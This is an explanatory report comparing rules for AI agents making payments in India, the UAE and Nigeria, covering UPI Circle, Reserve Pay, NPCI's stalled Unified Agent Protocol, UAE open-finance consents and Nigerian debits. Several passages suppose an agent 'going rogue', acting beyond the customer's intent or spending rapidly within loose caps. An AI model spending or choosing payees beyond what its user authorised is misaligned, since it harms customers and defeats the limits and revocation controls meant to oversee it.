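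In February 2026 Razorpay and NPCI announced a similar pilot, also with a small group of users, on Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. It covered the food delivery companies Zomato and Swiggy and the grocery service Zepto, according to Razorpay (2026). The pilot used only Reserve Pay, which restricts the agent more than UPI Circle would, because Claude can buy only from a company for which the customer has already reserved money.

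Banks limit each reservation to 10,000 rupees and 90 days, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Reserving the maximum at all three companies would tie up 30,000 rupees (about $315) of a customer's money.

In one of Razorpay's examples, the customer asks Claude to order samosas and tea for colleagues at the office. Claude presents options from Zomato and places the order after a single confirmation. In another, the customer wants an Italian dinner for two for under 1,000 rupees, and Claude picks the restaurant and the dishes, again confirming once.

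A person still approves each order, but in the chat instead of on a PIN page. Zomato asks the customer's bank for a sum within the reserved amount, and the bank has no reason to refuse.

Pine Labs, which sells payment technology to merchants, went further in its marketing when it launched P3P, a protocol for payments by AI agents, in June 2026. "The consumer authorises once, upfront," the company said, after which the agent browses, selects, negotiates and pays (ANI, *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions*, 2026). P3P relies on the "single block and multiple debits" function behind Reserve Pay, and on UPI's One Time Mandate, a permission for a single later debit. It also uses HTTP 402, a web standard that lets one program request payment from another. A separate system, Grantex, identifies the agent, enforces the spending limits and keeps records.

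P3P was the only one of the four to launch as a live product, and the first business to go live on it was Gullak, an app for saving in digital gold. The customer sets a target price, and the agent buys if gold reaches it. The agent doesn't browse or negotiate, because the customer has already fixed the seller, the product and the condition for buying, so an ordinary program could do the same job.

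### What the Unified Agent Protocol would add

Each of these projects had its own way of deciding which agents to trust. Under UPI Circle, a bank reviews every app it brings onto the network. With P3P, a merchant or bank has to accept Grantex's account of who the agent is. These arrangements are manageable for a few pilots but would become expensive if hundreds of AI companies wanted to connect to hundreds of banks.

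Under NPCI's Unified Agent Protocol (called the Unified Agentic Protocol in some reports), NPCI would register and verify AI agents, and check that the customer had authorised the agent and how far that authority went. According to Outlook Business, the agents could come from a merchant's app, a payment platform, an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, or a specialist company. Banks, merchants and technology firms would not have to negotiate separately with each other. Debits, credits and settlement between banks would work as they do now.

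Reuters reported further details on 1 September 2026, citing three unnamed sources. The protocol was expected to draw on UPI Circle and Reserve Pay and to let agents make small payments without approval for each one. Merchants would be able to connect to it directly. Customers would set when an agent could pay and how much, and NPCI would build in spending limits, identity checks and audit trails (records for reconstructing a payment). NPCI also planned rules on liability, but the sources gave no details.

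The sources said the 10,000-rupee and 90-day limits on Reserve Pay might change for AI agents. The limits would probably have to change, because a full reservation would last the Bengaluru household about three weeks if it bought all its groceries from one online shop.

NPCI expected agents to start with small, frequent purchases, and later to place orders when a sale started or invest when a price crossed a threshold. Customers would notice a wrong grocery order on delivery but might not notice a wrong investment for months.

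NPCI would only check that a payment request was genuine, as it does today, and would not see what the agent bought. This is good for privacy, but it limits which of a customer's rules the network could enforce. It could enforce "no more than 2,000 rupees a week" or "only this shop", but "only food" would be harder because many shops that sell rice also sell headphones. NPCI's audit trail would presumably show the agent, the shop, the sum and the permission. To find out whether the agent had bought the right thing, an investigator would also need the shop's order and the customer's conversation with the AI company. Neither report covers whether AI companies would have to keep those conversations or hand them over.

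### The launch that did not happen

NPCI planned to launch the protocol at Global Fintech Fest on Thursday, 10 September 2026. Late on Wednesday, the payments industry learned that the launch would not go ahead. Business Standard reported on Friday, citing five people aware of the matter, that NPCI had put the protocol on hold while awaiting clearance from the Reserve Bank. NPCI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

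The concerns included user protection, governance standards, and the risks and liabilities when an agent "goes rogue". Two of the five people expected NPCI to work on these concerns over the next few months before seeking approval again. Another complained that existing rules assume human users, and said the industry needed enforceable guidelines for agents that start and authorise payments. One argued that India needs its own protocol, at a time when Visa, Mastercard and Google are developing theirs.

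NPCI launched two AI products at the festival, AiNxt and AtOM. They automate internal work at banks and payment companies and do not make payments for customers, according to Business Standard's *NPCI launches two new agentic AI platforms* (2026).

Two senior Reserve Bank officials spoke at the festival as the launch fell through, and neither mentioned the protocol. On the Wednesday, Deputy Governor Rohit Jain argued that a tool that summarises an internal document should not face the same expectations as a system that executes financial transactions. In *Emerging Technologies in Finance*, Jain (2026) said that firms that rely on automated systems must be able to "intervene before a small mistake becomes a much larger one". That is difficult when an agent can spend a month's allowance in a few minutes.

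On the Thursday, Governor Sanjay Malhotra cautioned financial technology firms against "scaling first and seeking clarity or forgiveness later". In *Shaping the Next Decade of Finance*, Malhotra (2026) pointed them to the Reserve Bank's regulatory sandbox, where they can test products on real customers under supervision. His remark applied to the whole industry, and there is no sign that he had NPCI in mind.

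Banks also wanted more than the existing rules offered. At the festival, Challa Sreenivasulu Setty, chairman of State Bank of India, called for "know your agent" frameworks covering identity, authentication, consent, transaction limits and revocation, according to Business Today's *Agentic AI in Banking* (2026). The phrase adapts "know your customer", the rule that banks must verify their customers' identities.

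### A veto or a routine step?

There are three reasons to call the hold a veto. NPCI is unlikely to have scheduled a public launch if it had expected to lack clearance on the day. The sources also said that NPCI would seek approval "again", which implies that it had already asked without success. Finally, NPCI cannot settle the concerns alone. It can write technical limits into a protocol, but the Reserve Bank decides which payments may skip a second authentication factor and how banks must compensate customers.

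The Reserve Bank of India's *Payments Vision 2028* (2026), published that March, lists 15 initiatives for the period to December 2028, including a switch for turning off any type of digital payment and shared liability between the banks on either side of a fraud. None concerns payments by AI agents, although the document leaves room for additions. If the Reserve Bank wants its own rules for AI agents in place before it clears the protocol, the hold could last much longer than a few months.

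However, NPCI's features often wait for the Reserve Bank's approval. In July 2025, payments by connected devices were also "pending regulatory approvals", according to Business Standard's *Smart devices to be next bastion for UPI with IoT-ready payment system*. They launched on schedule three months later, and the Reserve Bank itself unveiled them, as Business Today's *RBI rolls out AI-based UPI HELP, IoT payments, new credit features* (2025) reports. The Reserve Bank has not publicly refused the protocol, and there is no report that it ordered Razorpay or Pine Labs to stop. It has also changed course after consultation, when it dropped the one-hour delay on large transfers.

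The comparison with 2025 is weak in one respect, because the device payments were approved in time and the protocol was not. The stated reasons for holding the protocol were about substance, so the hold is more than a paperwork delay. But the Reserve Bank seems to object to the unanswered questions about liability and control, not to AI agents paying as such.

In the Reserve Bank's most recent statement on the subject, a speech it put online on 7 December 2026, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. said, "The answer is not to resist greater autonomy." He wanted banks to establish what an agent is authorised to do, enforce those limits, and let customers monitor, restrict or revoke the authority, according to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). NPCI designed much of the Unified Agent Protocol to do these things.

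Swaminathan also asked whether a customer who lets an AI assistant analyse their monthly spending has authorised it to buy anything. A register of permissions could settle that by recording what the customer had allowed. He then asked how a bank can distinguish a payment the customer authorised from one the customer never intended but an agent made with their genuine credentials. The protocol would help if it gave agents their own identity, so they no longer had to use the customer's. It would not help when a registered agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing.

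By early December, neither NPCI nor the Reserve Bank had announced a clearance or a new launch date. Until they do, an AI agent paying over UPI must stay within limits that NPCI first set for relatives paying by phone, or within a sum reserved for a single merchant.

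## How does the UAE let licensed third parties act on a customer's account?

The UAE's central bank directly licenses companies that start payments for customers, and banks have to accept their requests. In India, a payment app needs a bank to sponsor it before it can start UPI payments. The UAE licence also lets a company, with the customer's consent, tell a bank that the customer wants to open a savings account or tell an insurer to cancel a policy.

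The rules are in the Open Finance Regulation of the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE). The CBUAE issued the first version, Circular 7 of 2023, on 31 December 2023. Circular 3 of 2025 replaced it and came into force on 10 July 2025, according to Pinsent Masons.

### Who must take part

CBUAE's *Open Finance Regulation* (2025) requires firms licensed by the central bank to open their customers' accounts to third parties. These firms include banks, insurers, insurance brokers, finance companies, payment firms, exchange houses and loan crowdfunding platforms. The requirement applies to banks and insurers first, and the central bank will announce later phases. A third party gets access only if the customer has expressly consented and passed an authentication check.

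According to Clifford Chance's *UAE Open Finance Regulation* (2024), a law firm's guide to the 2023 version of the Regulation, a bank must maintain a secure online interface for third parties and cooperate with them openly and promptly. It may share only its own customers' data, not data that another firm has given it. The Regulation also bans data scraping, which it describes as extracting customer data into a locally saved file.

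### What a third party may start

Under CBUAE's *Open Finance Regulation* (2023), a third party "initiates" when it sends an electronic instruction to transfer, withdraw, redeem, sell, order or cancel something, or when it passes on the customer's agreement to open an account or enter into a contract. The bank or insurer always carries out the transaction itself.

The products in scope include payment and savings accounts, term deposits, cards, standing orders, direct debits, foreign exchange, loans, mortgages and insurance. Products under the securities regulator are in scope only with its approval, so a third party cannot place share orders by default.

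The 2023 version also listed what a third party may not do unless it holds a further licence for the activity:

- hold or transfer customers' money
- advise a customer on a particular account or financial product, or recommend one
- take a fee or commission from the product's provider
- process data about a customer's health, even with the customer's explicit consent
- negotiate, effect or enter into an agreement or transaction on a customer's behalf
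- sell or underwrite insurance.

A third party may give general information about the kinds of product on the market. For example, it could explain how fixed-term deposits work, but not name the best one for a particular customer.

### Getting a licence

Under the 2023 version, only a company incorporated in the UAE could apply for a licence. It could apply for data sharing, which means collecting a customer's account information in one place, for service initiation, or for both. Once the applicant had met every condition, the central bank had 60 working days to decide. If the bank did not answer in time, the application failed.

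The company had to hold at least one million dirhams (about $272,000) in capital, or the central bank's estimate of the cost of closing it in an orderly way, if that was higher. The 2025 version has articles on the same subjects, and on professional indemnity insurance (cover against customers' claims), risk management and record-keeping.

Banks, insurers and licensed payment firms do not need a separate licence. They notify the central bank of the service they plan to offer and wait for its approval, under the same 60-day rule.

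The 2023 version let technical service providers, such as companies that supply software or hosting, work without a licence if they only supported licensed firms and did not directly carry on a regulated activity. The licensed firm could not pass its legal responsibility on to them. AI companies might prefer to use this exemption and supply a licensed firm instead of becoming one.

### The Hub and the Trust Framework

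In the UAE, every licensed third party connects to a single gateway, the API Hub, in which each bank has its own section, whereas a payment initiation firm in the EU may have to connect to thousands of banks. The Hub handles consent records, access tokens, data formats and routing, according to *UAE Open Finance Architecture v2.1*, a page on the unofficial, volunteer-run AlTareq Community Site.

The Trust Framework holds the register of network participants and the digital certificates they use to prove their identity to each other. A program without a certificate cannot send the Hub a request. The Regulation adds "common infrastructural services", shared functions that support access to accounts across banking and insurance.

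The central bank established the Hub under the 2023 version, whereas under the 2025 version it licenses and supervises the Hub, which has its own requirements for capital, governance and fees. IBS Intelligence, a financial technology publication, names Nebras as the licensed platform, but an official page, Open Finance UAE's *Open Finance Platform* (2025), still names Al Etihad Payments as owner and operator. In either case, the central bank owns the company it supervises.

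A single gateway makes supervision easier because the central bank can find every third-party payment in one place, but a fault in the Hub could stop third-party payments at every bank at once.

### A taxi ride, from consent to payment

Suppose a passenger in Dubai wants a taxi app to charge their bank account after each ride. The taxi company has no licence, so it works with a licensed payment firm. The steps below follow the official text of version 2.0 of the technical standards and the text of version 2.1 reproduced on the AlTareq Community Site.

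1. In the app, the passenger agrees to pay up to 150 dirhams (about $41) a ride and 1,000 dirhams a month. The app explains that the end of a ride will trigger a payment.
2. The payment firm sends this permission to the Hub as a signed request. It encrypts the taxi company's account details so that the passenger's bank can read them but the Hub cannot, as AlTareq Community Site's *Delegated SCA* explains.
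3. The Hub checks the firm's certificates, its role in the Trust Framework, and the form of the request. The bank confirms that it supports this kind of permission.
4. The app sends the passenger to their own bank. The bank authenticates them with at least two factors and shows the names of the payment firm and the taxi company, the limits and the expiry date. The passenger chooses an account and approves.
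5. The bank marks the consent as authorised and returns the passenger to the app. The payment firm gets a digital access token and never sees the passenger's bank password.
6. A week later, a ride costs 62 dirhams. The payment firm records that the ride has ended and asks the Hub for the payment. The Hub checks the consent and the limits, and the bank checks the payee, the balance and its own fraud and money-laundering rules. The passenger doesn't authenticate again.
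7. The bank sends the money over Aani, the instant payment network. It has three seconds to get the payment to Aani, and then reports the result through the Hub.

Each request includes the number of the consent that authorizes it, so the bank can tell the taxi payment from one the passenger makes in the bank's own app. The device and program IDs in UPI Circle serve a similar purpose in India.

### How long a permission lasts and what limits it

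A customer can approve many future payments at once, for at most a year. Open Finance UAE's *Multi-Payments*, part of the central bank's official standards, lets the amounts and dates vary.

| Permission | Who can receive the money | Limits | What the customer does each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recurring | Normally one payee, named at the start | The amount and schedule, agreed at the start | Nothing further |
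| Variable on demand, named payees | One account, or any of up to ten | At least one cap, which the Hub enforces | Whatever event the customer and the third party have agreed |
| Variable on demand, open payees | Any account in the UAE that the payment systems can reach | At least one cap, which the Hub enforces | Whatever event the customer and the third party have agreed |
| Delegated authentication | Named or open payees | Caps in the third party's own app, and the bank's usual limits | Passes a two-factor check that the third party runs |

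Version 2.0 left the caps on payments to open payees entirely to the third party. Neither the bank nor the Hub could check them, according to Open Finance UAE's *Payments with Open Beneficiaries and optional Delegated Authentication*. Under version 2.1, every permission for such payments needs at least one cap on the size of each payment, the number of payments in a period, or their total value in a period, according to AlTareq Community Site's *Variable On Demand*. The Hub rejects payments that exceed the caps.

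A cap on each payment may not be enough. If a household limits an AI agent to 300 dirhams a payment and sets no other cap, a faulty agent could make forty payments in an afternoon, totalling 12,000 dirhams (about $3,270), without breaking the permission. With a monthly cap of 2,000 dirhams as well, the Hub would stop the agent after six payments.

Most of the amounts in Open Finance UAE's *Limits and Constants* are minimums for the limits that banks apply, and the central bank does not set a low ceiling as NPCI does for UPI Circle. A bank's limit must be at least 200 dirhams for payments to another person or business, 800 for open payees, and 2,500 under delegated authentication. If the bank's own app allows more, the bank must also allow more through third parties, typically up to Aani's limit of 50,000 dirhams (about $13,600). Delegated authentication, however, does have a ceiling of 1,000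 dirhams a payment for the first three to five months, then 5,000 for a similar period.

Open Finance UAE's *Common Rules and Guidelines* also forbids banks from slowing payments with cooling-off periods for new payees or other limits on timing. In India, NPCI caps a new UPI Circle delegate's spending for the first 24 hours, and the Reserve Bank considered a one-hour delay on large transfers. The UAE's central bank seems more worried that banks would use such limits to obstruct their competitors. That concern is reasonable, but the ban leaves a customer whose AI agent is deceived on its first day with only the caps they chose and the bank's ordinary fraud checks.

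### Proof that the customer agreed

For every payment under a long-lived consent, the third party needs an event that shows the customer's agreement. The customer learns what counts as an event when giving consent, and the third party must store a record of each one in case of a dispute. Examples in the standards include a passenger or shopper tapping a wristband, a customer's phone being at a coffee kiosk, and cameras recognising a car's licence plate at a petrol pump while someone asks for fuel.

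In all these examples, a person is present and wants something. Nothing equivalent happens when an AI agent orders rice because it calculates that the kitchen is running low. The customer and the third party are free to choose the conditions, so they might agree that the agent's calculation counts. But the calculation would be evidence of the agent's reasoning, and only indirectly of the customer's wishes. A message from the customer saying "order the usual groceries" would be much better evidence of what the customer wants.

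The official standards also distinguish payees that the customer lists in advance from payees chosen later. The customer doesn't have to be present or do anything for a payment to a listed payee, but starts a payment to an unknown payee in the third party's app, under conditions agreed in advance. An agent that moves money among a customer's own accounts, or buys from a few named shops, therefore fits the rules better than one that searches the internet for the lowest price.

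Under version 2.0, a third party that makes payments to open payees must also have controls on what can trigger them, such as a list of approved shops or a check on the time and place of the payment. It must ask the customer before an unusual payment goes through. One of the standard's examples is a gym payment at 3 a.m. or from another city. An AI agent might shop at 3 a.m. because delivery is cheaper, so the third party would need to tell legitimate payments like this from fraud.

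### Delegated authentication

With delegated authentication, the third party checks the customer's identity so the bank doesn't have to. The customer approves the arrangement once with the bank, then confirms their identity in the third party's app, for example with a fingerprint or face scan. Each payment needs two authentication factors, and the third party must report the check to the bank.

This permission is the least suitable of the four for software that works alone. The third party must tell the customer on the consent page that "no payment will be taken automatically", according to the AlTareq Community Site. An agent could choose the shop and fill the basket, but the customer would have to approve the payment.

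### Cancelling a permission

A third party must offer a dashboard that lists the customer's permissions and the payments made under each one. AlTareq Community Site's *Consent Management Interface v2.1* describes two controls on this dashboard, revoke and pause. If the customer revokes a permission, the Hub marks it as revoked and no more payments can go through under it. If the customer pauses a permission, the third party records the pause in its own system and stops sending requests, but the permission remains valid at the Hub and the bank.

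Pausing a misbehaving AI agent's permission depends on the third party's own software, so a payment could still go through if that software is at fault. Revoking the permission takes effect at the Hub, and the customer can also cancel through their bank, whose dashboard must show the permission. Neither pausing nor revoking reverses payments that have already gone through.

The third party may also request only the access its service needs. AlTareq Community Site's *Consent Requirements* rules out requesting access for future features, and a bank may reject a request disproportionate to the service. For example, permission to check a balance before a payment does not allow the third party to track the balance throughout the day. A general-purpose AI assistant would probably need several narrow permissions, which is safer for the customer but means more screens to read.

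### What is live

The central bank published four final versions of the standards between November 2024 and January 2026, according to CBUAE's *Standards* (2026). Companies were applying for licences while the rules were still changing. Tarabut, an open banking company already licensed in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, received in-principle approval in August 2025, as Open Banking Expo's *Tarabut secures in-principle approval from UAE central bank* (2025) reports.

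The system's public brand is Al Tareq. In an early launch under that name, Commercial Bank of Dubai opened its retail current and savings accounts to Pay10, a payments company. Customers could share their data and start payments, according to FF News' *Pay10 and Commercial Bank of Dubai Launch Open Finance*, which calls the launch one of the first large-scale retail implementations. First Abu Dhabi Bank also completed live transactions with Pay10, but in controlled use ahead of a wider launch, according to IBS Intelligence. By April 2026 the digital bank Wio had connected its accounts, and Abu Dhabi Islamic Bank had become the first bank with a licence to act as a third party, according to the AlTareq Community Site.

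In August 2026 Commercial Bank of Dubai, which had already opened its own accounts to third parties, introduced a service for paying from accounts at other banks. Its customers can use one app for money they hold at several banks, and the other banks still keep the deposits.

More banks seem to be preparing to do the same. The OpenID Foundation, which certifies software for secure login and data sharing, lists apps from Mashreq, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic as having passed the UAE's security tests for third parties (*Certified CBUAE FAPI 2.0 RP Message Signing ID1*). The certificate is not a licence, but the listings suggest that large banks, which already have customers and approvals, may become the main third parties. That would leave less room for the start-ups that the Regulation was partly meant to attract.

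### What would an AI agent be under these rules?

Only a company can apply for a licence, so software cannot hold one. An AI agent's legal position therefore depends on the company behind it.

An AI company could apply for a licence itself. One million dirhams is a trivial sum for a company such as OpenAI or Google, and the harder problem is the list of prohibited activities. If a customer asked an assistant which savings account to open and it named a bank, it would probably be giving advice, which the 2023 version defined broadly enough to include an opinion or evaluation meant to influence a choice. The ban applies to financial products, so recommending a brand of rice would not count as advice. But a general-purpose assistant answers both kinds of question, and the company would have to keep them apart or get a further licence.

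The ban on effecting transactions for a customer is less clear. The Regulation defined a transaction as something the *customer* initiates through the third party. When software moves 500 dirhams to savings every time the balance passes a threshold, the customer has set the rule in advance, and the standards explicitly allow such transfers. It is harder to say that the customer initiated an early loan repayment when an AI agent decided on its own to make it. The central bank could reasonably treat this as the company acting on the customer's behalf.

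An AI company could instead work through a licensed firm, as some payment companies already do. Apaya, which connects merchants to payment services, uses NymCard's licensed infrastructure, according to Open Banking Expo's *Apaya and NymCard partner to bring real-time payments to UAE merchants* (2026). In a similar arrangement, the AI company's partner would handle the Hub and the certificates and take on the legal responsibility. The bank would show the customer both companies' names on the consent screen.

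Whether the AI company would then count as a technical service provider is debatable. The 2023 definition was wide and included processing data and obtaining account information. But a technical supplier such as a hosting company doesn't decide where the customer's money goes. If the AI company chose the shop and the amount and sent its partner a finished instruction, the partner would be passing on the AI company's decision. The AI company's claim to be only a supplier weakens as it decides more.

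Some AI companies might avoid open finance. An agent could log in to the bank's website with the customer's password, but this might breach the ban on scraping. Card payments are a more promising alternative. *Bringing agentic payments to life in the UAE* (Singh, 2025) describes a pilot by Mastercard and the retail group Majid Al Futtaim of an AI assistant that buys cinema tickets. Visa has started a programme to prepare banks for AI agents, with Emirates NBD, Mashreq and ADCB in the first phase (TRENDS MENA, *Visa expands AI-driven payments program across CEMEA region*). Both follow the card networks' rules and do not depend on the Hub, so the central bank's consent standards would cover only some of the payments that AI agents make.

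### Does the 2025 law reach technology companies?

Federal Decree-Law 6 of 2025, the new central bank law from September 2025, may narrow the exemption for technology suppliers. It added open finance services to the activities that need a licence (Krutilins and Margerison, 2026, in *Fintech 2026*). Until then, the licence requirement came from the central bank's own Regulation.

The law also extends the central bank's authority to anyone who carries on, offers, issues or facilitates a licensed activity, directly or indirectly, using any technology. An AI agent that lets a customer start a bank transfer from a chat window seems to facilitate service initiation. On a literal reading, the company behind it comes under the central bank's authority even if it never handles the money and a licensed partner sends the instruction.

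Such a broad reading of the law would also cover the cloud company that hosts a bank's servers and the phone maker whose fingerprint sensor approves the payment. The central bank is unlikely to want licence applications from all of them. Its exemption for technical service providers shows that it had already distinguished support from the regulated service itself. However, the exemption is in a circular, which cannot override a law, so an AI company using it would depend on the central bank continuing to read the law narrowly.

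The most plausible boundary is control over the transaction. A company that only supplies a language model to a licensed app resembles a hosting company, but one that keeps the customer relationship, interprets the request and chooses the payee performs much of the service and would have a weak case for staying outside the rules. A foreign AI company with customers in the UAE but no office there is the hardest to classify, because the 2023 version required applicants to incorporate in the country.

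### Is a licence worth its cost?

The best argument for licensing the company behind the software is that the central bank could then supervise it directly, by inspecting its records, ordering changes to a faulty agent and withdrawing the licence if the company ignored the order. The evidence of what the customer asked for is usually on the AI company's servers. If only its partner has a licence, the central bank has to obtain that evidence through a contract between the two companies.

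A faulty update to an AI agent can affect every customer on the same day, whereas a careless person overspends from one account. If 2,000 customers each lost 500 dirhams, the total would be one million dirhams, which is all of the minimum capital in the 2023 version. For a popular agent, insurance and the central bank's power to demand more capital would therefore matter more than the minimum.

Before serving its first customer, a start-up with two developers would need $272,000 that it could not freely spend, a UAE company, insurance and security certification, and it might have to wait months. Large AI companies and banks could meet these requirements easily. Requiring every maker of an AI agent to hold a licence could therefore leave customers with a few large providers, which would make a fault at any one of them more damaging.

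Working through a licensed partner reduces that cost, and the partner has a reason to check the software because the rules don't let it pass responsibility to a supplier. But the partner can demand high fees or refuse a competitor, much as a sponsoring bank can in India. This is still probably the better starting point for small companies whose agents buy from a few named shops under tight caps. The case for a separate licence is stronger when an AI company serves many customers through several partners, because no single partner would see the whole risk.

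## What can software start on its own in Nigeria?

Software in Nigeria can collect a loan repayment or renew a subscription without the customer doing anything at the time, using direct debits and saved cards, which are both older than AI agents. Nigeria has no working equivalent of the UAE's API Hub, because the open banking system that the Central Bank of Nigeria planned to launch in August 2025 did not open. Since July 2026 the central bank has limited each customer's mobile banking app to one device at a time, so an AI agent can't easily share the app.

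### Who may run mobile money

The central bank issued its first mobile money framework in 2009 and most recently revised it in 2021. A bank, or another company licensed by the central bank, may run a service. One firm has to be the "lead initiator", which runs the service and answers to the central bank for it. Phone companies may carry the messages but may not be the lead initiator.

The central bank excluded phone companies from offering mobile money because it wanted to keep control of monetary policy and have only firms it licensed offer financial services. A different regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission, oversees phone companies. Some analysts blame the exclusion for the weak uptake of mobile money, according to the International Bar Association's *Financial inclusion in Nigeria*. Instant bank transfers probably also contributed, because Nigerians with bank accounts have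 had them since 2011 and so had less need for mobile money.

Companies that are neither banks nor phone companies eventually built large services. OPay and PalmPay, for example, hold mobile money licences and have tens of millions of users.

In 2018, the central bank introduced a licence for payment service banks, which phone companies can own through a subsidiary with at least 5 billion naira in capital (about $3.6 million). These banks can take deposits, move money and issue debit cards, but they cannot lend. At least a quarter of each bank's outlets must be in rural areas. MTN and Airtel, the two largest phone companies, opened theirs in 2022.

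MTN's payment service bank had a software failure within days of its launch. It sued 18 other banks to recover 22.3 billion naira (around $54 million at the time), telling the court that about 700,000 transactions had wrongly sent the money to some 8,000 accounts at those banks. The failure did not involve AI, but it shows how much money an automated fault can move before anyone stops it, even at a licensed company with a large parent.

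Mobile money accounts have limits that depend on how thoroughly the provider has identified the customer. A customer on the lowest tier can typically send 50,000 naira a day (about $36) and hold 300,000, while one on the highest tier can send 5 million a day. These limits also apply to software that pays from the account, so a low-tier wallet with a small balance is a simple way to cap the losses from an AI agent's mistakes. The software can't have its own wallet, because the provider must link each personal account to an identity number. Many providers use the Bank Verification Number (BVN), which connects a person's accounts to their fingerprints and photograph.

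### Debits that the customer approves once

The Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System (NIBSS), which runs the main instant transfer network, also processes direct debits. A central bank regulation has covered these debits since 2018.

Suppose a gym in Lagos charges 15,000 naira a month (about $11). The member approves a mandate, on paper or electronically, that identifies the gym, the account, the amount and the period. The gym's bank sends each month's request through NIBSS, and the member's bank pays it. The member does nothing after approving the mandate. A mandate for a variable bill, such as electricity, can allow the amount to change.

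In one common electronic method of approving a mandate, the customer sends 50 naira from the account that the company will debit. The payment proves that the customer controls the account, but it is weak evidence that they understood the mandate. India's AutoPay screens, which include a 1-rupee payment, have a similar problem.

A Nigerian direct debit is limited mainly by its mandate. In India, the central bank also caps debits made without a PIN. An AI agent that compares shops would need a mandate for each one.

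Under the Global Standing Instruction, which the central bank introduced in 2020, a lender can recover overdue sums from a borrower's accounts at other banks. The borrower agrees to this when taking out the loan. The Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System (NIBSS) finds the accounts through the borrower's Bank Verification Number (BVN). If a borrower owes 200,000 naira to one bank and keeps 80,000 at a second and 150,000 at a third, the lender can trigger a recovery from both accounts without asking the borrower again. It can recover the loan and the interest, but not penalty charges.

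This debit reaches further into a customer's accounts than any other automated debit in this comparison. The central bank accepted it because the payee is a regulated lender, the debt already exists and the recovery is meant to be a last resort. Under those conditions, it would be of little use to an AI shopping agent, which has no existing debt to collect and decides for itself whom to pay.

### Saved cards and payment requests

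A Nigerian who buys something online with a card normally types the card's PIN and then a one-time code. If the customer saves the card, the payment company stores a token, a substitute for the card number that works only through that company. The shop can use the token for later charges, such as a monthly film subscription, usually without the customer entering a code again.

A token gives software more freedom than a mandate does. The token doesn't restrict the amount, though the shop's terms may describe a fixed monthly charge. The card's spending limit, the bank's fraud checks and the right to dispute the charge protect the customer. An AI agent inside a shopping app could therefore use the customer's saved card to order from that app's sellers at any hour.

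Under the central bank's 2023 rules for contactless cards, a customer can tap to pay up to 15,000 naira at a time and 50,000 a day without a PIN. A person still has to hold the card to the terminal. Similar limits per payment and per day could work for software.

In a merchant request, the shop's software sends a bill to the customer's phone, and the customer starts the payment by approving it. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Payments System Vision 2025*, an earlier strategy, promised to review the potential of such requests. They would suit an AI agent that fills the basket and leaves the customer to approve a single screen with the shop's name and the total, though the agent couldn't pay when the customer was unavailable.

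Instant transfers are push payments, so they also normally need the customer to start them. The limits are high, at 25 million naira (about $18,200) for individuals and 250 million for companies. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on the Review of Operations of the NIBSS Instant Payments System* (2022) requires banks to accept an indemnity, a promise to cover the bank's loss, from customers who want to send more than certain thresholds. A company that signed one and let software send its transfers would bear the risk of the software's errors as well as its staff's.

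### What open banking would let outside firms see

Nigeria issued Africa's first open banking framework in February 2021 and finished its Operational Guidelines in March 2023, according to BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper. The 2021 framework divides what firms can share into four categories and rates the risk of each.

| Category | Examples | Risk rating | Who may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
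| Product information and service touchpoints | Fees, interest rates, locations of cash machines | Low | All participants, including firms without a licence |
| Market insight transactions | Statistics on groups of customers, with no individuals identified | Moderate | All participants, including firms without a licence |
| Personal information and financial transactions | Balances, bill payments, loan repayments | High | Firms in the central bank's sandbox, licensed payment firms, other financial institutions and banks |
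| Profile, analytics and scoring transactions | Credit scores, income ratings | High and sensitive | Licensed payment firms, other financial institutions and banks |

The framework sorts participants into four tiers. Tier 0 covers firms without a licence, Tier 1 covers firms testing products in the sandbox under the central bank's supervision, Tier 2 covers licensed payment firms and other financial institutions, and Tier 3 covers commercial banks.

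An AI company without a licence could therefore build an assistant that compares banks' fees. To tell a customer whether they can afford Friday's rent, the assistant would need the customer's balance and upcoming debits. To get that data, the company would have to enter the sandbox, get a licence or work with a licensed firm.

The 2023 Guidelines call the institution that shares the information an API provider and the firm that receives it an API consumer. The API consumer must obtain the customer's consent, and the provider may release personal data only with that consent. Customers must renew their consent every year, and also after 180 days without using the API consumer's service. The 180-day rule resembles the six-month rule for software linked through UPI Circle.

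These renewal rules work well for an app the customer has forgotten, but less well for an AI agent that checks a balance every morning, because it is unclear whether the agent's activity counts as the customer using the service. If it does, the 180 days never run out, and only the annual renewal would remind the customer that the permission exists.

The customer's consent would be linked to their BVN, and a central registry would identify every participant, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's open banking to launch in August after four-year wait* (2025). A bank could use the registry to reject a request from an unknown firm, much as the UAE's Hub rejects a program without a certificate.

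### Does it let a third party start a payment?

The framework covers payments and remittances among other banking activities, and it describes APIs as giving access to "data or service". Under that wording, a bank could offer an API that lets an outside firm send a payment order.

The detailed rules, however, cover four categories of information about products, markets or customers. None of these categories includes instructions to move money, so the framework sets no risk rating, access tier or spending limit for them. The UAE's standards do set detailed conditions for such payments.

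On the better reading, Nigerian open banking would let a firm read an account, but starting a payment would depend on other rules. An AI agent could use open banking to see that a customer has 60,000 naira and that a 45,000-naira school fee is due. To pay the fee, the agent's maker would still need a direct debit mandate, a saved card or the customer's approval of a transfer.

This separation limits the harm from a faulty agent, but reading data is also risky. An agent that knows when a salary arrives could time its purchases for that day, and a fraudster who gained access could use the same information to make a scam call more convincing.

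### The launch that kept moving

In April 2025 the central bank announced that open banking would go live that August, according to Mondaq's *Nigeria's Fintech Regulatory Framework*. Techpoint Africa's *Delayed launch casts doubt on Nigeria's open banking rollout* reported that nearly a month after the expected date, the central bank had neither confirmed a launch nor explained the delay.

In October, Chai Gang, a deputy director in the central bank's payments policy department, told a conference session that open banking "hasn't gone live yet". TechCabal's *Nigeria's open banking is still in the works* (2025) reports that the central bank was still working on governance and common API standards.

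Before the delay, banks had objected to giving NIBSS central control of the system. The central bank responded by setting up committees of bankers and other financial firms' employees, which it does not directly control, as TechCabal reported that April. This probably made banks more willing to take part. But banks have the most to lose from sharing their data, since a competitor could use it to offer their best customers a cheaper loan, so committees led by bankers have little reason to hurry. Later accounts still place the registry with NIBSS, including The Guardian Nigeria's *Open banking roll out*, which also records doubts about whether banks will really share their data.

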